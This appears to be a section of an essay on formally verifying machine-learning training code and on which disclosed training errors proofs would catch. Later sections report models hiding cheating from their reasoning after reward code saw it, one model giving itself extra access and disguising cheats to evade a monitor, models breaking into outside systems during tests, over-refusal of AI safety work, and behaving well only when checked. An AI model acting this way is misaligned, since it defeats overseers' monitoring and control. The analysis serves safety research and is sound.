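Most of these requirements are short when stated precisely. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. The counting condition from the sorting example also works for data handling, where each training example must occur as many times across all the chips combined as it does in the batch. The loss is harder to specify because someone has to express mathematically what the network should learn.

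### Gradients that are right on average

Certigrad, the training system that Selsam and colleagues built in Lean in 2017, represents a model as a graph. Each node either computes something from earlier nodes or draws a random number. The loss is the average cost over all possible draws, which a program usually can't compute exactly, so it makes some draws and estimates the gradient from them. The main theorem is

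E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)].

Here g is the graph, θ the weights, X the values at the nodes, E the average over all draws, and ∇θ the gradient with respect to the weights. In words, the estimates from the program bprop average to the true gradient.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ = 3, and draws z = θ + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is z², so the average loss is θ² + 1 and its true gradient is 2θ = 6. Two common ways to estimate this gradient give the following results.

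| Noise in this draw | Hold the noise fixed and differentiate: 2(θ + noise) | Multiply the cost by the noise: (θ + noise)² × noise |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8 | 16 |
| −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Average over all draws | 6 | 6 |

Both methods satisfy the theorem. A program that mistakenly treated z as a constant would return 0 every time, and its proof would fail. But the theorem does not limit how large the error in a single estimate can be. The typical error is about 2 for the method in the middle column and about 15 for the one on the right, and the larger error could make training much slower. Selsam and colleagues therefore also proved that Certigrad can rewrite a model to use the method with the smaller error without changing the model's loss.

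They began with a program that always returned 0 and used the failed proofs to work out what it should compute. Once this simple version was correct, they wrote a faster one that reuses intermediate results and proved that the two agree. The extra code was short, but they found two mistakes in it while doing the proof.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. Selsam and colleagues wrote a procedure that proves these assumptions hold for particular models, and applied it to a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Trained on two processor cores, the network improved at the same rate as in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, but each pass through the data took 7% longer.

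Selsam and colleagues did not prove every part of the system correct. They assumed standard facts about real numbers and integrals as axioms instead of deriving them. A wrong axiom can make false statements provable. For example, if x/x = 1 holds even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their early axioms omitted some necessary conditions, and adding these gave the theorem more preconditions but did not change the program. An unverified C++ library, Eigen, did the matrix arithmetic, which takes most of the running time. The theorems also don't cover ADAM, the optimiser used in the experiment. The running program used floating-point numbers, which only approximate real numbers, and Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this "technically invalidates the specification".

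### What TorchLean adds

TorchLean, the Lean framework by George and colleagues, lets a programmer define a network once, in a style close to the popular framework PyTorch, and then run it, train it or prove things about it. Its gradient theorem is

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s.

G is the network's graph and x is its input. DG(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the superscript T swaps its rows and columns. The list s contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each output. Weights count as inputs here, so the result includes their gradients.

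The proof combines a separate derivative rule for each kind of operation, so a developer who adds an operation has to prove only the rule for that operation. The proof also has to show that backprop adds up the contributions when the network uses one value several times. In y = x² + 3x, for example, x affects y through both terms. At x = 2 the terms contribute 4 and 3 to the derivative, which is 7, and a program that overwrote one contribution with the other would get it wrong. Some operations need an extra condition. For example, ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, needs one because it has no derivative at 0.

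Certigrad's theorem covers random draws inside the model, while TorchLean's is about graphs without them. TorchLean covers many more of the parts that modern networks use, including attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words. George and colleagues also prove equalities between the ordinary attention formula and the calculation used by FlashAttention, a fast method that computes attention in blocks, but these proofs don't cover the GPU code that performs the calculation.

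TorchLean also catches some errors before a program runs, because the type of each array includes its shape. A common mistake in other frameworks is to add a list of numbers down the columns of a table instead of along the rows. If the table is square, the program still runs and gives a plausible answer. In TorchLean, the programmer has to state how to expand the list to fit the table.

The most important addition is the treatment of numbers. The same network definition can use any of several number systems.

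| Numbers | Purpose | What George and colleagues proved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems about gradients | The formula above |
| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | Limits on the total rounding error | Rules for combining the errors of single operations |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers, modelled bit by bit | Running the network inside Lean | Basic arithmetic agrees with the row above if nothing overflows or becomes invalid |
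| The processor's or GPU's own numbers | Fast execution | Nothing, so users must trust or test them |

The bit-level model is far too slow for training large networks. In a test with a neural controller, one stage took PyTorch about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The bit-level model can still serve as a reference for testing faster code. GPU kernels are also available, but George and colleagues say the proof does not cover them.

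### Turning a rule into a loss

A proved gradient is only as useful as the loss it belongs to. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, used Isabelle to turn rules about movement into loss functions. One rule, for example, requires a path to stay at least 0.1 away from a certain point at all times. Their loss L(ρ, P, γ) takes a rule ρ, a path P and a smoothing number γ. They proved that

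L(ρ, P, γ) tends to 0 as γ tends to 0, exactly when P obeys ρ.

The smoothing is necessary because training needs derivatives, and logical rules have abrupt changes. They wrote the derivative of L as a separate function and proved it correct. Isabelle then generated OCaml code for both L and its derivative, which PyTorch called during training. They were partly motivated by an earlier project whose code did not match its paper. The code defined "not equal" differently and had no loss for rules with "until".

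In the experiments, a network learned to imitate a curve while also trying to obey a rule. When the rule was to avoid a point, the rule's loss fell from 0.0789 to 0.0239, but the imitation became less accurate. Another rule required the path to stay below a certain height until it had moved far enough to the right, and the trained network crossed that height slightly too early. The theorem still held, because it concerns the loss and not the path a network produces. The tests took from a few minutes to a few hours, and the OCaml code could not use a GPU.

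The proof also treats numbers as exact. To combine two conditions, the loss uses a smooth version of the larger of a and b:

γ × log(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)).

With γ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, the formula should give 4 for a = 4 and b = 0. But e^800 is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number, so code that follows the formula literally returns infinity. The distances in these experiments were probably too small to cause this. Programmers usually avoid the problem by first subtracting the larger exponent from both, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic.

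Several other methods turn logic into a loss, and some have worse faults. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) examined six of them in Rocq and found errors and gaps in the published literature. One of the six, based on the logic of Łukasiewicz, gives each statement a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true). With their scoring of comparisons, "3 ≤ 1" gets 0.5, and "or" adds the two scores, with a maximum of 1. "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" therefore scores 1, although it is false. A network trained on such a score could get a perfect score while breaking the rule.

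A sound logic can still train a network badly. Gödel's version scores "A and B" by the lower of the two scores, so raising only the higher one doesn't change the result. Affeldt and colleagues note that no existing logic has every desirable property, so developers have to choose.

### Splitting the work across thousands of chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the model and the data across several. Suppose a program needs 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. One chip can compute the first half, 17, and another the second half, 53. They then exchange results and add them, an operation called all-reduce. If the programmer forgets this step, one chip continues with 17 and the other with 53. The program doesn't crash, and training may continue for weeks before anyone notices the error.

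Adding across the wrong group of chips is an equally easy mistake to make. Suppose chips 0 and 1 handle one half of the batch and hold partial results 1 and 2, while chips 2 and 3 handle the other half and hold 3 and 4. The correct sums are 3 for the first pair and 7 for the second. If the code adds across all four chips instead, every chip gets 10.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, counted between 25 and 28 bugs of this general type in each of three training frameworks. Their tool compares two descriptions of a full training step. One is the ordinary model, f, written as if for a single machine. The other is the execution plan, g, which records what every chip computes and sends. TrainVerify tries to prove that

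g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

This is translation validation again, with the solver Z3 checking each plan before training starts.

The whole formula is too large for Z3 to handle at once, so TrainVerify shrinks the problem in two ways. It cuts the model into stages and proves that each stage of the plan matches the same stage of the single-machine model. It also shrinks the arrays. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result comes from the same formula with different inputs, so a tiny matrix can stand in for one with thousands of rows, as long as each sum keeps at least two terms. With only one term, there would be no addition to check. Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that a result for the small arrays extends to the full ones. That argument is on paper, so it belongs to the trusted base.

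In a test on 14 recreated real bugs, TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It also exposed new faults in nnScaler, the framework it was built on. In one, a plan split a text between chips but not the table of word positions. With eight words on two chips, the network would treat the fifth word as the first. Two other kinds of fault happened to be harmless in the observed cases.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a later tool that does most of its work without the solver. Scalify applies rules to both descriptions, such as "transposing a table twice gives back the original". Whenever a rule shows that two expressions are equal, Scalify puts them in the same class. If the final outputs of the two programs end up in the same class, the programs are equivalent.

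| Model | Tool | What it checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | TrainVerify | A training step on 512 GPUs | 12 minutes |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | TrainVerify | A training step on 8,192 GPUs | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | TrainVerify | A training step on 2,048 GPUs | 9 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Scalify | Running the model on 32 cores | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Scalify | Running the model on 32 cores | 2 minutes 37 seconds |

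The times are not directly comparable, because Scalify was tested only on the use of a finished model, which involves no gradients or optimiser, and on far fewer chips. The published version of TrainVerify, by Lu and colleagues, needs eight hours for the largest Llama model, which is short compared with a training run that lasts for weeks. Zulkifli and colleagues write that it takes days on that model, and an early version did need up to 47 hours for the largest models. Scalify does have an advantage in equipment, since it ran on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, while TrainVerify used a machine with 1.34 terabytes.

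Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks and caught 17 of the 19 bugs that the researchers recreated. It can catch, for example, code that confuses two ways of rearranging a table. If the table has rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), swapping rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6), while cutting the same numbers into pairs gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). Both results have the same shape, so a program that uses the wrong method keeps running with the wrong numbers. When Scalify reports a mismatch, it points to the line of code where the two descriptions it compares diverge, but the cause may be a missing rule rather than a bug.

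Both tools leave gaps. TrainVerify checks nnScaler's internal graph rather than the program that nnScaler generates from it, and it reduces the optimiser to a simple local update. Developers sometimes change the mathematics on purpose to reduce communication between machines, for example by letting each word use only the parts of the model on certain machines. TrainVerify can replace such a shortcut with the exact version before checking, but it then checks a slightly different program from the one that trains the model. Scalify depends on 25 families of hand-written rules, about 6,500 lines of code. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a newer tool that finds rules during the check and compares versions of a model written in different frameworks.

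Testing remains a useful alternative, especially for frameworks that don't produce a suitable graph. *TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate numbers in a distributed run with those in a reference run. Rounding causes small differences, so the tool calculates how large these could plausibly be and reports anything larger. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework that TrainVerify cannot check directly.

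### Compilers and kernels

A tensor compiler replaces groups of array operations with faster ones. For example, if a program takes positions 2 to 6 of a list, counting from 0, and then positions 1 and 2 of the result, the compiler could replace both steps with one that takes positions 3 and 4 of the original list. The general rule for combining such steps must be correct for every list and every choice of positions, and for arrays with any number of dimensions.

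*TensorRight* (2025) introduced a tool that automatically proves such rules for arrays with any number of dimensions of any size. Earlier proofs this general required manual work in a proof assistant. The rules came from XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs that Google and Amazon use with their own chips. According to *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025), XLA uses more than 175 rules, and TensorRight has proved 115 of them in full generality.

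The proofs cover up to two thirds of the rules, but a smaller part of the compiler. They apply to the rules as the researchers wrote them for TensorRight, so a programmer can still make a mistake when putting a rule into XLA's own code. They also leave out the later stages, which turn array operations into instructions for a particular chip. CompCert's proof, by contrast, covers the compiler's own functions almost all the way to assembly code.

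GPU kernels are further from being proved correct. A full proof would need a mathematical model of the chip's instructions and of thousands of threads running at once, which would be more complicated than the processor models used in the proofs of seL4 and xv6. Much of the code also comes from hardware vendors who don't publish it, which Lu and colleagues give as one reason not to try to verify the whole stack. They point instead to separate tools that look for memory errors in GPU kernels and for deadlocks, in which chips wait for each other forever. These tools can rule out some failures, but they don't show that a kernel computes the right numbers.

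### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000, the available numbers are 8 apart, so the result of each addition is rounded to the nearest multiple of 8. The total can therefore depend on how the terms are grouped.

| Grouping | Sum in brackets | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
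| 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) | −100,000,000, because −99,999,999 is not available | 0 |

Splitting a sum across chips changes how the numbers are grouped. A single chip that adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000, 1 and 1 in that order gets 2. If one chip adds the first and third numbers while another adds the second and fourth, their partial sums round to 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which add up to 0. The two programs would pass TrainVerify's equivalence check, because they give the same result in real-number arithmetic.

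*Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) presents Lean proofs about a common notation for multiplying and adding arrays. The proofs hold in any semiring, which is a number system that obeys certain laws, including (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Real numbers and integers form semirings, but floating-point numbers don't, because they break this law. The proofs therefore can't simply carry over to training code that uses floating-point numbers.

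In most sums the differences are tiny, and training tolerates some noise. But these proofs can miss bugs that matter only because of rounding. Many training programs use BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 binary digits of precision. Just above 1, its numbers are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. After a thousand such updates, the weight should be 2 but is still 1. Programs avoid this by also keeping a 32-bit copy of each weight. Lu and colleagues mention programs that wrongly update only the BF16 copy as a kind of bug that TrainVerify does not cover, since both copies would be equally accurate with real numbers.

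One way to get a theorem about the actual numbers is to prove a limit on the error. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs).

If all the numbers are positive, this guarantee is strong. The sum of three numbers is off by at most about one part in eight million. But for the sum in the table, it only limits the error to about 24, when the right answer is 1. Gradients contain both positive and negative numbers, and each training step starts from the rounded results of the last, so a limit proved this way for a complete run would probably be too loose to be useful.

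The alternative is to specify the result down to the last bit. This requires reproducible training, in which the same inputs always produce identical weights. Developers would have to fix

- the order of every addition, both within a chip and between chips;
- the number format and the rounding rule for each operation;
- the version of every kernel, since a library may choose a different one for a different array size or chip;
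- the number of chips and the way the work is divided among them;
- the random numbers and the order of the training data.

George and colleagues list several of these among the conditions under which a GPU kernel could match its specification. They warn that parallel sums and some attention gradients may add their terms in an unpredictable order. Fixing the order can slow the computation, because a chip may have to wait for one result when another is ready. It would also tie a run to one arrangement of chips, which is inconvenient when some of them fail. Reproducibility would give a bit-level proof a single result to describe and let a second team check a run by repeating it, though it would not show that the code is correct, since any bugs would repeat too.

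### The trusted base that would remain

A team that used every method in this section on one large training run would still have to take some things on trust. The table compares these with what seL4's users have to trust on a 32-bit Arm processor.

| | seL4 | A large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that runs | About 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code | Most of the framework, compiler, kernels, communication libraries and drivers |
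| Specification | 4,900 lines | The single-machine model, the loss and the rules for handling data |
| Arithmetic | The machine's own integers | Mostly real numbers in place of rounded ones |
| Proof tools | Isabelle's small core, and two solvers for the machine code | Lean, Z3, about 6,000 lines of TrainVerify and a paper argument |
| Hardware | One processor core | Thousands of chips and the network between them |

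In conference slides, Lu and colleagues roughly estimate that the training stack contains millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs. Each million lines is about 650 times as much as seL4's unproved code. Existing proofs cover little of this code. TrainVerify checks a plan but not the code that carries it out, and the theorems of Certigrad and TorchLean apply to networks written in those systems, not to PyTorch.

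The assumption that hardware computes correctly is also weaker at this scale. According to the same slides, training Llama 3 took up to 16,000 GPUs and about three months, or around 1.4 million chip-days. Even if a chip silently gave a wrong result only once in a million days, a run of that size could still produce one or two. Proving the code correct would not prevent these errors, though repeating some of the calculations on other chips could reveal them.

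Loss functions, optimisers and the code that divides up batches could be verified fairly soon. They are small and have clear specifications, and AI agents have already completed a proof about the whole xv6 operating-system kernel. Open-source compute kernels are a plausible next step, though verifying them requires a model of the chip. Easier proofs won't help outsiders verify closed libraries, because only the vendor can read the code.

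## Which known training errors would this discipline have caught?

Of sixteen publicly described errors in training or running language models, eight involved code that departed from a clear specification. A proof could in principle have caught those eight, but checks that take much less work would have caught most of them.

### A reversed rating

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue stories in ways that people would rate highly. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict the ratings. The training program then tried to maximise the average of

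rating(y) − β × log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

Here y is a piece of text, π(y) is its probability under the model in training, ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, and β is a positive number. The second term is a penalty that keeps the model close to ordinary language.

A rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have made the model produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the net effect was to reverse only the ratings. The table shows the calculation for three made-up continuations with β = 1.

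| Continuation | Original probability | Rating | After correct training | After training with reversed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 60% | +1 | 92% | 17% |
| Hostile | 40% | −1 | 8% | 83% |
| Gibberish | One in a million | 0 | Under one in a million | Under one in a million |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a training run in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The people rating the text had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, so the model soon learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

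The researchers had written down the formula, which is the specification. An attempt to prove that the code computes it would have failed. A proof about gradients alone, like Certigrad's, could have missed the bug, because a program can compute the exact gradient of the wrong quantity. A simpler condition would also have ruled out the bug, namely that training must not make a text less likely when its rating goes up and nothing else changes.

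### An average of averages

Gradient accumulation saves memory by processing a large batch of examples in small groups, adding up their gradients and updating the weights once at the end. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) explains that four groups of eight examples should have exactly the same effect as one batch of 32.

In October 2024 a user called bnjmn_marie reported that training losses differed depending on whether gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in smaller groups, was on. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirms this and traces the error to the default loss functions in the company's widely used Transformers library. The library calculated the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) in each group, then averaged the results. This is correct only if every group has the same number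 of tokens.

Suppose one group has 2 tokens with a loss of 4 each, and another has 8 tokens with a loss of 1 each. The average over all ten tokens is (8 + 8)/10 = 1.6, but the average of the two group averages is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, because it gives each token in the short group four times the weight of each token in the long one. Adding up all the losses and dividing once by the total number of tokens fixes this.

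*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the training software company Unsloth, points out that training on several GPUs uses the same technique, so large runs had the problem too.

This specification also existed beforehand. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation* still describes the method in terms of the larger batch it stands for. Trying to prove the two calculations equal would have required assuming that all groups have the same number of tokens, which is rarely true of real text. The error doesn't depend on rounding, so even a proof attempt using exact real numbers would have exposed it.

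### Rewards that depended on the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, or have another model check it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, its evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out its bad intentions while still acting on them.

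Three companies have accidentally let a model's reasoning affect its reward. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a few science and engineering tasks. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that a separate, much smaller error of this kind had already affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training.

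OpenAI found its own case by automatically scanning past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Google's case gives the best measurement of the harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs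 in the solutions are a fair measure of how much the model cheated, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

The specification takes one line. For every task t, answer a, and pair of reasoning texts c and c′,

reward(t, a, c) = reward(t, a, c′).

This resembles seL4's confidentiality theorem, which also compares two runs that differ only in something that must have no influence. The rule was written down in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, where a paragraph added in December 2025 says that the company had continued its practice of not training on reasoning (Anthropic, 2025). But a written rule does not stop code from breaking it. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible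 for checking all of them for this mistake.

OpenAI's investigation found no sign of serious damage. A standard measure of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning stayed about the same throughout. In its review, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining doubt is about rare events. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized the model only in those episodes, training could have taught it not to mention that desire without changing the standard measure.

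### A compiler fault in a running service

Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault occurred while Claude models were answering users, not during training, and Anthropic reported no effect on training. A fault like this could still affect reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it generates, because errors in choosing words would change the examples it learns from. Training code for TPUs may also pass through the same compiler.

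The fault began with a rounding problem. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely next token, because one part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3005, which rounds to about 0.3008 in the 16-bit format. If the program keeps only tokens whose probability reaches the highest rounded value, it compares 0.3005 with 0.3008 and drops the token. The compiler was allowed to mix the two formats, so its specification would not have ruled out the problem.

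The engineers added a workaround for a rounding problem. In August 2025 they fixed the problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a compiler bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. The bug occurred only for certain batch sizes and model settings, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

Users noticed the error before Anthropic's tests detected it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong word. Two other faults at about the same time made the complaints harder to interpret. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. The other was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

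The fast method may make mistakes about unlikely tokens but must never drop the most likely one. That specification is easy to state, but proving that the compiled code meets it would require a model of the chip and a proof about the compiler, and nobody has either. Anthropic instead switched to the slower, exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The seL4 team made a similar choice when it designed the kernel to need fewer difficult proofs.

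Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) also lists several rounding errors in versions of Google's Gemma model, which Unsloth investigated because their loss values disagreed. One version stored word positions as BF16 numbers, which have only 8 binary digits of precision. Position 257 therefore rounds to 256, and the network receives the same value for both positions. A proof about real numbers would not have caught this error, because the formula was correct.

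### When the code does what it was told

OpenAI's 2019 project also trained a model to write summaries. OpenAI told the raters who compared summaries to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. The raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. As far as anyone knows, the code was correct. A limit on copying would have been easy to specify, but the researchers realised they needed one only after seeing the results.

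Faulty training tasks are a common form of this problem. For example, a task might reward a program for passing certain tests, and the model might pass them without solving the task. Anthropic screens tasks before training and fixed many faults this way, but some got through. The company thinks errors in building these tasks may have contributed to Mythos Preview's habit of giving itself more access than it should have when something blocked its work.

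Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, also had its reasoning exposed to graders. Redwood Research attributes this to Anthropic not having decided whether it wanted to avoid such exposure. A proof could not have helped, because there was no agreed requirement to prove.

Correct code can also produce a bad model from bad data. Anthropic found that a recent model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. An imbalance between two sets of training data had taught it to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Daniel Han of Unsloth described another case in a 2024 talk published by AI Engineer. Examples for training Llama 3 began with two copies of the marker for the start of a text, but prompts to the finished model had only one, which made the model less accurate.

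Even a reversal like OpenAI's can come from data alone. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance, deliberately marking the harmful answer as better. The reward models then gave harmful answers higher scores on general questions too. Training on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, did not have this effect. The gradients and the loss could be correct in both cases.

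### Sixteen errors, sorted

| What went wrong | Errors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code departed from a clear specification | OpenAI's reversed ratings; gradient accumulation; the reasoning errors at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (two); Anthropic's routing and compiler faults | 8 |
| Code carried out a wrong or unclear intention | Copied summaries; faulty training tasks; the exposed reasoning of Opus 4 | 3 |
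| Wrong data or settings | Excessive refusals; the doubled start marker; the setting that produced Thai characters | 3 |
| Arithmetic or hardware | Rounding in Gemma; rounding that dropped the most likely token | 2 |

Some of these placements are uncertain. The companies have not published the code behind the reasoning errors, and a wrong setting may have caused some of them. Both faults in the last row were in arithmetic, and neither was a hardware fault.

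The proportions are weak evidence of how often each type of error occurs, because disclosed errors are a biased sample. Nine of the sixteen come from Anthropic, probably more because it is willing to publish them than because its code is worse. Even Anthropic said it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did about the 2025 faults. Developers also fix many errors without telling anyone, and they can't report the ones they never notice. Redwood Research points out that training can mask a fault, so that the model still looks good although its behaviour is slightly worse. The sample therefore probably contains too few errors that weakened a model without visible symptoms.

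### Cheaper checks

A small test with a known answer, or a comparison with a second version of the same calculation, would probably have exposed most of the errors in the first row.

| Error | A cheap check |
|---|---|
| Reversed ratings | Train briefly on two texts with known ratings and see which becomes more likely |
| Gradient accumulation | Process two texts of different lengths together, then separately, and compare the gradients |
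| Rewards that depended on reasoning | Change the reasoning, keep the answer, and see whether the reward changes |
| Compiler fault | Compare the fast method with an exact one, for many batch sizes |

The people who found the accumulation error in effect did the second check, since turning the setting off gives an independent calculation of the same result. Redwood Research suggested the third check. It tests the one-line specification directly, and a computer can run it on every training task.

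Redwood Research also suggests that a person read 100 random examples of what the graders receive. This is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's error in Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| OpenAI's error in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Anthropic's earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

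A reader would need to check at least about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing an instance of the last error. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger Anthropic error would have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. By comparison, the proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 or 12 person-years.

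Searching for errors after the fact is less reliable. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access. In August it found that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. All four incidents happened during testing rather than training, so they are not among the sixteen errors.

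Monitoring during training has similar limits. Anthropic gave its monitor examples of known ways to cheat, and the monitor flagged about 90% of them as severe. It did not reliably detect when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the examples repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of its disguised cheats fell below the threshold for severe.

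Proof is most valuable where a fault is rare or depends on an unusual combination of conditions, as the compiler bug did. It can also take little effort if the code is designed for it. A developer could write the reward code to receive only the task and the answer, and a type checker could then confirm that the model's reasoning never reaches it, much as F* stops HACL* code from branching on a secret. This would cover every task and episode, including the rare ones that a person reading samples would miss. But the guarantee would apply only to text that the program labels as reasoning, and Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders have to see it.

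### Should unsolved science come first?

Many researchers would spend the effort elsewhere, because nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable model to reliably do what its developers intend. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a strong case that the training method itself is at fault. The paper considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings a gain G, the penalty is L and the monitor catches the agent with probability p, breaking the rule pays on average whenever

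G > p × L.

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is only 5, so training favours breaking the rule. A better monitor might catch that violation 20% of the time, which would raise the expected penalty above the gain. But training would still favour any violation that the monitor catches only 5% of the time, and further training could teach the agent to find one. Baum concludes that better monitors help but do not solve the problem, and that more training can make such an agent less safe.

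Formally verified code would carry out this flawed method exactly. Baum uses the argument to explain the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, and if it is right, no check on the training code would have prevented the attack. On the reasoning errors, Redwood Research's review similarly notes that rewarding a model's answers can change how it reasons even when the graders never see the reasoning, and that new models may pick up bad habits from the outputs of older ones. Either effect could matter more than the accidental grading of a few episodes.

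These are good reasons not to spend hundreds of person-years proving a training pipeline correct today, but much weaker reasons to skip a check that takes two weeks. The companies knew they should not train on reasoning and still did so by accident. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more work to AI systems, and more dangerous as models become more capable.

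The science also depends on code that does what researchers think it does. In Google's run, the grader could see the model's reasoning. Someone who didn't know this and counted only the cheating that the model openly mentioned might have concluded that the penalty was making the model more honest.

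## If the training code were proved, what would that guarantee about the network?

A proof of the training code would have ruled out OpenAI's reversed ratings. By itself, though, it would guarantee very little about how the trained network behaves, for the following reasons:

1. A proof shows that the training code meets its specification.
2. The specification describes a calculation: which loss to compute, how to find its gradients and how to update the weights.
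3. It does not describe what the finished network should do with inputs that were not in the training data.
4. The code can therefore meet its specification and still produce a network that does things its developers did not intend.

Suppose a network has to learn a function from two examples, in which 0 maps to 0 and 1 maps to 1. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x² fit perfectly. The loss and its gradient are 0 for each, so a correct optimiser that reaches either function will stay there. But for the input 3, the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Which one the optimiser finds may depend on the random starting weights, and a proof that the gradients are right holds in both cases.

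The same thing can happen with behaviour that matters for alignment. Suppose developers reward a model for reporting its own mistakes, and a person checks its work in every training task. A model that always reports its mistakes and one that reports them only when someone is likely to check would earn the same reward throughout training. They would behave differently only when working unsupervised.

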